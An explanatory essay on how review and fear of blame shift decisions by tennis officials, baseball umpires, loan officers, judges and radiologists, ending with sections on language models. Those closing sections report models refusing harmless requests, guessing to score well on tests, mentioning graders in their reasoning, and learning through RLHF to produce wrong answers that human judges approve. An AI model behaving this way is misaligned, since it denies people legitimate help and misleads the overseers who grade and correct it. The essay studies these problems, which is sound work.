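In 2004 Serena Williams lost a US Open match after a series of disputed calls. The controversy helped bring in a camera system called Hawk-Eye, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024). Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to work out where the ball, which is 67 millimetres wide, landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. The men's tour first used the system for reviews in March 2006.

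A line judge calls the ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's measurement. A player who disagrees can challenge the call, and a large screen shows Hawk-Eye's result to the players, officials and crowd. Each player has two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the call was right. Players rarely run out, so officials almost always face the risk of a public reversal.

Some reversals are more awkward than others. Suppose a line judge calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out. The challenger wins the point, which settles the matter. But if the line judge calls a good ball out, the call stops play, and the players can't resume the rally. The chair umpire has to judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or have it replayed. Whichever he chooses, one of the players may object.

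### More close balls called in

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared tennis officials' calls with and without review. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. The data cover 109 men's singles matches from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it, all played between 2005 and 2008.

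Hawk-Eye's records did not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them. For example, if a ball landed out but the players hit at least three more shots, the officials must have judged it in. Separate records of challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed. The chair umpire can also overrule a line judge, so the study measures the whole crew's decisions, not any one official's.

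Without review, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of the balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the ball's speed, the score and the type of match. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. Officials seem to have required more certainty before calling a ball out.

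The rise narrowly missed statistical significance, and the fall could easily have been due to chance. Only about 560 of the balls recorded without review landed this close to a line. Including balls that landed slightly further in strengthens the evidence. Mistaken "out" calls fell by 7.7 points for balls that landed between 20 and 40 millimetres inside the line. The change just outside the line differed from the average change in the two bands inside it by 14.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

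Officials who only wanted to avoid reversals should have shifted toward "out" calls instead, because mistaken "in" calls were more likely to be reversed. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 percent of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6 percent of mistaken "out" calls. If officials otherwise considered the two mistakes equally bad, a reversed "out" call must have bothered them more than about 1.6 times as much as a reversed "in" call (33.8 divided by 21.6). That is plausible, since only a reversed "out" call leaves the chair umpire with another decision that the players can dispute.

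The shift may also have offset an earlier bias toward calling close balls "out". Without review, officials called "in" only about 43 percent of balls within 20 millimetres of the line on either side, compared with 49 percent under review. Almog and colleagues note that the earlier bias fits research on how people see moving objects.

### Did review cause the shift?

Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments. Of the seven tournaments without it, 71 percent belonged to the tour's top tier, compared with 46 percent of those with it. When the researchers compared only tournaments they observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points. With so few tournaments left, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

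Other evidence makes a coincidence less likely. The share of close balls that officials called "in" was falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review, and rose at about the same rate afterwards. A senior tennis official from the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls "in", and that the pool of umpires and their training had not changed substantially.

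The researchers also looked at officials' calls after a reversal in the same match, which avoids comparing tournaments. Officials became less likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, and more likely after it overturned an "out" call. Each additional reversal of an "out" call changed that likelihood by 8.9 points more than a reversal of an "in" call did.

A challenge may itself make officials more careful, even if Hawk-Eye shows that they were right. The researchers therefore compared reversed calls with challenged calls that were confirmed. A reversed "out" call moved later calls 11.5 points further towards "in" than a confirmed "out" call. A reversed "in" call moved them 6.7 points further towards "out" than a confirmed "in" call, though this estimate is less certain. The difference between these two effects could have been due to chance. So there is better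 evidence that officials try not to repeat a publicly corrected mistake than that they react more strongly to one kind of correction.

Players decide when to challenge, so even these comparisons are not experimental. The study also can't show whether officials were responding to a machine in particular. They might have behaved the same way if a panel of human experts could have reversed their calls as quickly and publicly.

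### Did officials become more accurate?

People who expect a machine to catch their mistakes may take less care, or they may take more care to avoid being corrected in front of a crowd. Early accounts of the tennis research suggested that umpires took more care. In 2024, Kellogg Insight reported that their overall mistake rate had dropped by 8 percent.

The November 2026 version is more cautious. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the estimated mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, with a standard error of 0.8. That is a fall of about 8 percent, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that officials became more accurate, and none that they became careless.

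Accuracy may have improved only where there was room for improvement. In the study, the mistake rate for serves did not change overall, while the rate for other shots fell by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, although that figure is also uncertain. Serves averaged 150 kilometres an hour, and officials knew when each one was coming and roughly where it would land, so they were probably already concentrating as hard as they could. Other shots averaged 83 kilometres an hour and could land near any line.

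For serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, or about 23 percent, when their calls were subject to review. They could not see these balls any better than before, so changing their threshold could remove some errors only by adding others, and here it added more than it removed. Similarly, the loan officer who already reads every account carefully can respond to a heavier penalty only by refusing more people.

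### When the shift makes review worth less

Tennis officials may make different mistakes after a tournament adopts Hawk-Eye, so the tournament could misjudge the system's benefit if it only calculates how many of their current mistakes the system would correct. Almog and colleagues estimated how large this error could be, using balls within 100 millimetres of the line.

| Mistakes left per 100 close calls | Without review | With review, if officials had not changed | With review, as observed |
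|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.61 | 3.71 | 4.10 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.28 | 6.49 | 4.92 |
| All mistakes | 13.88 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

Review removed 4.86 mistakes per 100 close calls, compared with the 3.68 it would have removed if officials had not changed their behaviour. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and correcting them costs nothing, the tournament could justify spending about 32 percent more on the system than a calculation that assumes unchanged behaviour would suggest.

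Because officials changed their behaviour, there were 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls left per 100 close calls than the simple calculation predicted. The change did more harm than good if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call (1.57 divided by 0.39).

Accounting for how review changes officials' behaviour can reverse a tournament's decision to buy Hawk-Eye. Suppose the system costs $50,000 per court for a week with 625 close calls, or $80 per call, and that an uncorrected "out" mistake costs the tournament $400 and an uncorrected "in" mistake costs $4,000. Review would save about $83 per call if officials' behaviour did not change, enough to justify buying it, but with the observed change it saves only about $74, which is less than it costs.

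In tennis, a mistaken "in" call is probably not ten times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, but such a ratio is easier to defend in criminal trials. Many people think convicting an innocent defendant is far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so a review system that made judges slightly more willing to convict could do harm even if it reduced mistakes overall.

If replaying a point does as much harm as leaving the mistake alone, correcting it gains nothing, and review is worth having only if officials make fewer mistakes to begin with. The raw figures imply 1.4 fewer initial mistakes per 100 close calls, but they leave out the adjustments made in the main analysis. With those adjustments, the fall in mistakes could have been due to chance, so the 32 percent gain is at least as uncertain.

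### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls a strike if he judges that the pitch passed through the strike zone, a rectangle above the plate, and a ball otherwise. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call by tapping his helmet or cap, and a camera system then determines the final call.

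Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong. It may then have none left when a call matters more, so some important wrong calls stand. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a Kansas City batter, Starling Marte, who took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone, but he did not challenge, and the inning ended.

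Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that baseball's automated ball-strike system overturned 54 percent of challenged calls in its first season, and that catchers challenged far more successfully than batters. The 54 percent figure is a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong, because players challenge only the calls they doubt.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined over 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. For each season they estimated where the boundary between called balls and called strikes lay, and how sharp it was. These estimates distinguish umpires calling fewer strikes, which moves the boundary, from umpires seeing the ball better, which sharpens it and leaves fewer pitches that could be called either way.

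Umpires had been improving for years, so the researchers used the trend from 2015 to 2025 to predict what would have happened in 2026 without challenges. The boundary of the strike zone umpires called was further in than predicted on both sides of the plate and at the bottom, and about as sharp as predicted. Umpires had become stricter about what counted as a strike, but their ability to tell close pitches apart had improved at about the same rate as before.

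Between 2015 and 2025, umpires wrongly called strikes on 42 percent of ordinary fastballs that were outside the strike zone but within three inches of its edge. In 2026, they did so on 25 percent. For fastballs inside the zone and equally close to the edge, they wrongly called balls on about 15 percent in both periods. Results were similar for most other kinds of pitch, except the changeup, a deliberately slow pitch, for which the share wrongly called balls rose from 13 to 18 percent.

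Wrong balls mostly stayed level, although a smaller strike zone should produce more of them. Umpires' long-term improvement probably reduced both kinds of mistake, roughly cancelling out the smaller zone's effect on wrong balls and adding to its reduction of wrong strikes.

Review also seems to have reduced favouritism. Before 2026, umpires tended to favour leading batters by giving them a smaller strike zone than other batters. That gap narrowed in the first season of challenges. Lee and colleagues note that studies of video referees in football also found that review reduced bias towards the home team but didn't remove it.

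Like the tennis officials, umpires reacted to individual corrections. After the system changed a ball to a strike, they called slightly more strikes on that side of the zone for the rest of the game. After the opposite correction they seemed to call fewer, but that could have been chance. Neither effect was detectable by the start of the umpires' next game. An umpire may therefore remember one embarrassing call for a while without learning much about the zone from the correction.

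### What else changed in 2026

The baseball evidence is harder to interpret than the tennis evidence because the league redefined the strike zone in the same season. The new zone runs from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height and is smaller at the top and sides than the one umpires had been calling. Early in the season, 9.6 percent of batters walked, compared with 8.4 percent in 2025, according to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026). Umpires may have called fewer strikes because they feared a reversal or because the new zone was smaller.

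Lee and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by measuring every season against the 2026 zone and adjusting their boundary estimates for the rule change. But the percentages of wrong calls don't include that adjustment, so some strikes counted as wrong in earlier years were correct under the rules at the time.

Umpires also received more help. They can talk by microphone to the camera system's operator, who may tell them they are calling strikes slightly too far off the plate, according to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has a hidden feature* (2026). It is unclear how many umpires use this. Private advice during a game could change where umpires call strikes even if none of them minded being publicly overruled.

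The timing also makes it uncertain how much of the change was due to challenges. FanSided's *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected* (2026) counted strikes called just outside the zone. They made up 2.1 percent of all pitches in 2024, 1.6 percent in 2025 and 1.5 percent in the first third of 2026. Most of the fall therefore came before players could challenge calls in regular-season games. FanSided suggests that umpires were preparing for the new system, but the league also began to grade them more strictly in 2025, which gave them a more immediate reason to change. If there was a sudden drop in 2025, a straight line drawn through the previous eleven seasons would predict too many strikes for 2026, and some of the 2025 drop would be wrongly attributed to challenges.

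The direction of the shift is not clear evidence of fear of reversal either. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding side challenged between 31 and 65 percent of pitches wrongly called balls, while batters challenged only 19 to 30 percent of wrongly called strikes. An umpire who wanted to avoid reversals should therefore have called more strikes, but umpires called fewer. Baseball also lacks the awkward reversal that may explain the same puzzle in tennis, because overturning either kind of call usually just changes the count.

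A shift in umpires' calls within a game is more direct evidence of blame avoidance than the change from one season to the next, because the rules stay the same throughout a game and the new strike zone cannot easily explain the shift. Suppose the batting team has lost both its challenges and the fielding team still has one. Nobody can now overturn a wrong strike, but the catcher can still overturn a wrong ball, so an umpire who wants to avoid being overturned has a reason to call more strikes. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos et al., 2026) found that unequal pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

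### When the machine advises first

A recommendation leaves the final decision to a person, but it can also affect what happens to them if they are wrong. Suppose a program recommends that a loan officer refuse a baker's application for a loan to buy a second oven. If she approves the loan anyway and the baker defaults, head office will ask why she ignored the program.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model how a program's recommendations affect people's decisions in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2025). A recommendation can give someone useful information, such as a better estimate of the risk. In their model, it also becomes the default choice, and departing from it carries a penalty. The penalty may come from the organisation, for instance if it audits everyone who overrides the program. It may also be psychological, because people dislike a loss more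 when they could have avoided it by following the recommendation.

Suppose we change the threshold model so that the officer is penalized only when she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. Each kind of error still does 1 unit of harm, and the penalty is an extra 2 units. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance of default after considering the program's information.

If the program recommends refusal, her expected loss is 3*p* from approving and 1 − *p* from refusing, so she approves only when *p* is below 0.25. If it recommends approval, her expected loss is *p* from approving and 3(1 − *p*) from refusing, so she approves whenever *p* is below 0.75. She therefore follows the recommendation for every applicant whose risk is between 25 and 75 percent. Without the extra loss, she would approve applicants whose risk is below 50 percent and refuse those above it.

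For example, she might put the baker's risk at 40 percent after taking into account the program's recommendation to refuse him. Approving him would do less harm on average than refusing him, but she refuses him because the bank has given her a reason to follow the program instead of her own judgement.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the program should sometimes withhold its recommendation. It could make one only in clear cases and leave the officer to decide the rest without a default to depart from. But she may then lose useful information about the hardest cases. The bank could show her the estimated risk without a recommendation, although she may still read a high number as a warning. Almog and colleagues cite evidence from Ruru Hoong and Bnaya Dreyfuss that less detailed risk scores can lead to better decisions.

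### Bail judges and lenient recommendations

A default can also counteract fear of blame. A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial faces much the same choice as a loan officer. Newspapers may print her name if she releases a man who then commits a violent crime, but nobody will ever know if she keeps a man in jail who would have stayed out of trouble.

Alex Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026). A program estimated each defendant's risk, and in some cases the judge also received a recommendation to be lenient, which meant not requiring the defendant to put up money. Albright compared cases with and without the recommendation where the risk information was the same. In marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40 percent.

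The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so information does not explain the change. Albright attributes it to protection from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that she had followed the official advice. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what lawmakers wanted, and followed it out of respect rather than fear of blame. The two motives are hard to separate because both would lead to more lenient decisions.

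The threshold model shows how much a recommendation could affect decisions by changing the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 10 for each detected error, the loan officer refused anyone whose risk of default was above about 18 percent. Suppose that a recommendation to approve halves her penalty for a default, while a recommendation to refuse doubles it. Her threshold would be about 29 percent when the program recommends approval and 11 percent when it recommends refusal, even if the program made its recommendations at random.

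More lenient decisions are not necessarily better. The recommendation probably corrected some unseen errors if judges had been jailing people out of fear, but it led to more crime if they had been right to hesitate before releasing people. Researchers cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The same program could have the opposite effect if it checked judges' decisions afterwards. In 2024, Almog told Kellogg Insight that if an algorithm could overrule decisions to release defendants, judges "might be biased to release fewer people". Judges have a reason to avoid releasing a defendant if they expect a public reversal, but less to fear from the release if a lenient recommendation is already in the file. Nobody appears to have tested both arrangements on the same judges.

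### Workers who did not want to look dependent

People may worry that following a machine's advice makes them look unable to do the job themselves. David Almog tested this in two experiments in 2025. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, participants ignored useful AI advice because they cared how others would see them, even though those opinions did not affect their pay. They did worse at the task as a result.

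For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's opinion would help decide whether they received more work. Some workers knew the evaluator could see how often they followed the AI, and others knew the evaluator could not. Workers whose reliance was visible followed the AI less often and made more mistakes.

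They did so even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling the evaluator that the workers had strong records did not solve the problem. The workers feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

Algorithm aversion cannot explain this result, because the image sorters used the AI more when nobody could see them use it. They expected somebody to judge their ability, and following the AI's recommendation looked like evidence that they lacked it. The bail judge had the opposite incentive, because she could expect people to judge her by a visible failure, and the recommendation helped her defend herself.

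A hospital or bank that records every use of an AI system may therefore make its staff use the system less well. An employer could reduce this problem by showing evaluators how accurate the final decisions were and hiding how staff reached them, if it can check accuracy independently.

### Radiologists who missed what an AI had flagged

In medicine, disagreeing with a machine can have legal consequences. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical malpractice case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan, and the patient was harmed as a result. In some versions, the radiologist worked without AI. In others, an AI system also missed the problem, or flagged it and the radiologist disagreed.

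The radiologist looked more negligent to participants after overruling an AI that turned out to be right. About 73 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 56 percent when the radiologist had not used AI. For lung cancer, the figures were 79 and 65 percent.

Agreement with the AI gave much less protection. When the AI had also missed the problem, 50 percent sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 64 percent in the cancer case. Both figures are slightly lower than for a radiologist who worked alone, but the differences could have been due to chance. Using AI therefore exposed this radiologist to a clear risk of extra blame without a clear benefit.

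Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Telling them that half of its flags were false alarms reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73 to 49 percent in the brain bleed case, because dismissing a flag then seemed less unreasonable. In the cancer case, the share fell from 79 to 73 percent, which could have been chance. When the radiologist had agreed with the AI, telling participants that it very rarely missed anything reduced the share from 50 to 34 percent in the brain bleed case.

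The participants were members of the public who read short summaries, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Every version also involved a patient who was ill, so participants never saw the many false alarms that radiologists rightly dismiss. Real juries don't see them either, because patients don't sue over a false alarm that the radiologist ignored. Hindsight bias may also make the flag seem more convincing than it was.

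Such verdicts could encourage defensive medicine. A radiologist who orders another scan whenever the AI flags something will miss fewer tumours, but more healthy patients will have unnecessary scans and biopsies. The experiment did not test whether radiologists do this. In a separate experiment with working radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

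### When advice protects and when it exposes

Whether a recommendation reduces fear of blame depends largely on which mistake people will see. Suppose the loan officer's program recommends approval. If she approves the loan and the borrower defaults, she can put part of the blame on the program. If she refuses it, she risks little blame, because no one will see whether the borrower would have repaid. A recommendation to approve therefore mostly protects her.

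A recommendation to refuse a loan mostly exposes the loan officer to blame. If she follows it, there is no loan to default. If she approves the loan and it fails, the file will show that she was warned. A program that recommends approving some applicants and refusing others can make her bolder with the first group and more timid with the second. Its overall effect on lending will depend on how often it makes each recommendation.

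A bank whose officers are too cautious could have the program recommend approval where the evidence supports it and say nothing about other applicants. Officers could then point to the recommendation if an approved loan defaulted, and the other files would carry no warning. If officers were too careless, the program could instead warn against loans where the evidence supports a warning and say nothing about the rest. The bank would need to know which problem it had, and it can't learn that from its records of defaults.

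A hospital has less freedom, because an AI system that looks for tumours is useful only if it flags them. But the hospital can still decide what to record. If it records the system's false alarm rate with each flag, and the radiologist notes why she disagreed, a later reader can judge whether dismissing the flag was reasonable. The brain bleed results suggest that including the false alarm rate alone could reduce the extra blame considerably.

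## Do AI systems respond to penalties in the same way?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developer then trains it further using rewards. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a grader scores each one. The training program then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones and less likely to produce answers like the low-scoring ones. The grader may be a person, another model that imitates people's judgements, or an automatic check. If the grader misses a fault, training does nothing to correct it, because the faulty answer scores as well as a sound one. If the fault helped the answer score well, training makes it more common.

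### How far the comparison with employees goes

Selection by a partial measure affects models in much the same way as employees. A bank that promotes only loan officers with few defaults will end up with cautious managers, even if none of them ever changed how they lend. Training selects among answers instead of people, but it also favours whatever scores well on the measure, whether or not fear or ambition is involved.

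No one has shown that models have anything like an employee's fear of punishment or concern for a career. A model does not lose salary or reputation when it gets a low score. The timing also differs. Indonesian officials stole less once they heard that auditors were coming, whereas a training score normally changes a model only after it has produced the answer being scored.

Models can sometimes take grading into account. They can respond to a scoring rule in their instructions, and some mention graders in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that during training the model mentioned graders more often in coding-agent tasks than in tasks about its conduct. This suggests that the model can recognise a test, but does not show that it is afraid of failing one.

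Developers also have an advantage over banks, because they can give a model thousands of harmless requests and count how many it refuses. Many of a model's unseen errors would therefore be found if someone wrote the right test.

### Why guessing pays

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In May 2025, the researcher Adam Kalai asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

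Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how tests are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random, which will be right about once in 365 times.

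Their remedy is to choose a level of confidence, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats "I don't know" when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying this condition by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* on each side cancels, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence *p* exceeds the chosen level *t*.

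If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say it doesn't know. At 80 percent, it would gain 0.2 points on average.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the cautious model says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting one in ten right.

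| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Cautious model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −260 |

When wrong answers are not penalised, the guessing model scores higher despite its 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers compete on these tests, so a model that admits ignorance more often may appear worse.

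Tests that penalize a false answer no more than an "I don't know" encourage models to answer too often, whereas the loan officer's incentives made her too cautious. Penalizing visible errors on these tests should help. It is also less likely to hide errors, because the examiner can see and count every question the model declines.

A penalty can still be too high. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model that is 85 percent sure should not answer, even though many users would want its answer. The right penalty depends on how much harm a false answer would do, which is greater for a drug dose than for a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match every penalty to its real harm, so they propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, much as some national exams state their marking rules. They want this done in the leading tests rather than in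 a separate test for hallucinations.

### What better grading would not fix

Kalai and colleagues argue that grading explains why later training fails to remove hallucinations, but they trace the origin of these errors to the first stage of training. A model cannot work out a birthday that appears only once in its training text from the rest of that text. They show mathematically that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after the first stage. Their argument about grading concerns incentives and does not measure how much hallucination would fall if the tests changed.

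The remedy also requires a model's confidence to roughly match its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's data showing that the confidence of GPT-4, an older model, matched its accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions before training by reward and less closely afterwards.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A test that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement, but Mythos 5.1's net accuracy was slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error.

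### Needless refusals

A model can also refuse a request it should have answered, much as the loan officer refuses a good borrower. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the news may report the answer and name the developer. A chemistry student who is refused help with a harmless question will probably look elsewhere. A developer that trains mainly against harmful answers therefore risks making its model refuse too much. Such a refusal resembles a defensive decision but may not be one, because nobody has shown that the model thinks refusing is the worse choice and does it anyway to protect itself.

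Researchers noticed early that AI models can refuse harmless questions. XSTest, a test from 2023, used harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse to answer.

Later work found that the problem often returns with new safety training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several training methods on fairly small models. R2D, an existing method, made models refuse most harmful requests but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. SafeChain, another existing method, reduced needless refusals but gave little protection against harmful requests. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though it still caused some needless refusals.

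### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a change in what it rewards its models for. It had previously trained them either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this was. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic device, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

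The new method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One grader scores its safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, on the same scale. The reward is

*r* = *h* · *s*

If a user asks how car thieves work, detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so they earn nothing. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a bare refusal is no longer the safest way to score well. A refusal can also earn a high reward if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative.

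OpenAI used this method for GPT-5, but comparing GPT-5 with o3 cannot isolate the method's effect because the two models differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained two smaller models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared answers to 2,000 real requests related to illicit behaviour.

| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
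|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

*(Helpfulness compares the two models in each pair. The remaining comparisons were ties.)*

In the matched pair, helpfulness improved much more than safety, on which Yuan and colleagues say the two models matched. The safe-completion model gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe than the refusal-trained model did, but it did slightly worse on malicious requests in OpenAI's automatic grading.

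OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and its automatic measure of helpfulness favoured that method. A bare refusal received the lowest possible score, even when a malicious request warranted nothing more. The outside reviewers' ratings are more persuasive because the reviewers used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's safety policy.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives instead of simply refusing.

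### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

By 2026 developers were reporting both kinds of error. Anthropic tested its models in seven languages with harmless requests on sensitive subjects and with clearly harmful requests. It ran each test without standing instructions and again on its claude.ai website, where it gives the model such instructions.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: no instructions | Harmless requests refused: claude.ai | Harmful requests mishandled: no instructions | Harmful requests mishandled: claude.ai |
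|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

On the website, every model mishandled fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. The increase in needless refusals was small, about one percentage point or less. This pattern looks like a change of decision threshold, similar to the one baseball umpires made when they started calling fewer strikes.

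A better model can reduce one error without increasing the other. On the website, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and mishandled about the same share of harmful ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model while still handling harmful requests well. On security-related coding tests, however, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

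Anthropic measured these low rates without the separate safeguards it adds to its public products, so they don't cover everything a user experiences. It acknowledges that Fable 5.1's computer security safeguards will block some harmless uses, because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. If these safeguards interrupted a security engineer's work, the table would not include it.

An outside test of biology questions found a much higher refusal rate. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless research requests to Claude Opus 4.7 five times each, and the model refused 91.7 percent of the time. When the requests were framed differently, the rate ranged from 83 to 100 percent. Twelve requests are too few for a precise estimate, and Opus 4.7 is older than the models in the table. Still, a developer's average across many subjects can hide a subject in which its model refuses almost every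 request.

Framing can also change how cautious a model appears. Across the whole set of biology requests, including riskier ones, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent in the standard version and 86.7 percent in one of the alternatives. A single refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when somebody words the task differently.

### Do frequent refusals make a model safer?

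*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26 and 40.7 percent of harmless requests, and the one with the highest refusal rate, Airavata, still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful requests. If the models differed only in their decision thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones.

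Many of the needless refusals concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. For example, Llama-3-8B declined to build a website because it would feature debatable content. Models that react to such surface features can refuse often and still miss a harmful request that is worded innocently.

Despite this result, making a given model more cautious may still involve a trade-off. The 21 models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and those differences can hide the trade-off within each model. Anthropic did find a trade-off when it compared the same models with and without instructions, and that comparison is better evidence on this point.

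### When people approve wrong answers

Wrong answers that look right are harder to catch than refusals, and training on human approval can make such answers more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that were small even at the time. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model earns rewards for answers that people like, or that a program predicts they will like.

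One task was to answer questions about a long passage and argue for the answer. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on a reward modelled on people's general preferences between chatbots, and another on a reward modelled on judgements of this kind of argument. The other task was to write programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests. The researchers chose that reward because people who check programs tend to try a few simple cases.

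The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved: before training | Wrong answers approved: after training |
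|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were only slightly more likely to be correct after training than before. Approval rose because people had become worse at spotting errors. In one version of the reading task, people misjudged 58.5 percent of answers after training, which is worse than chance.

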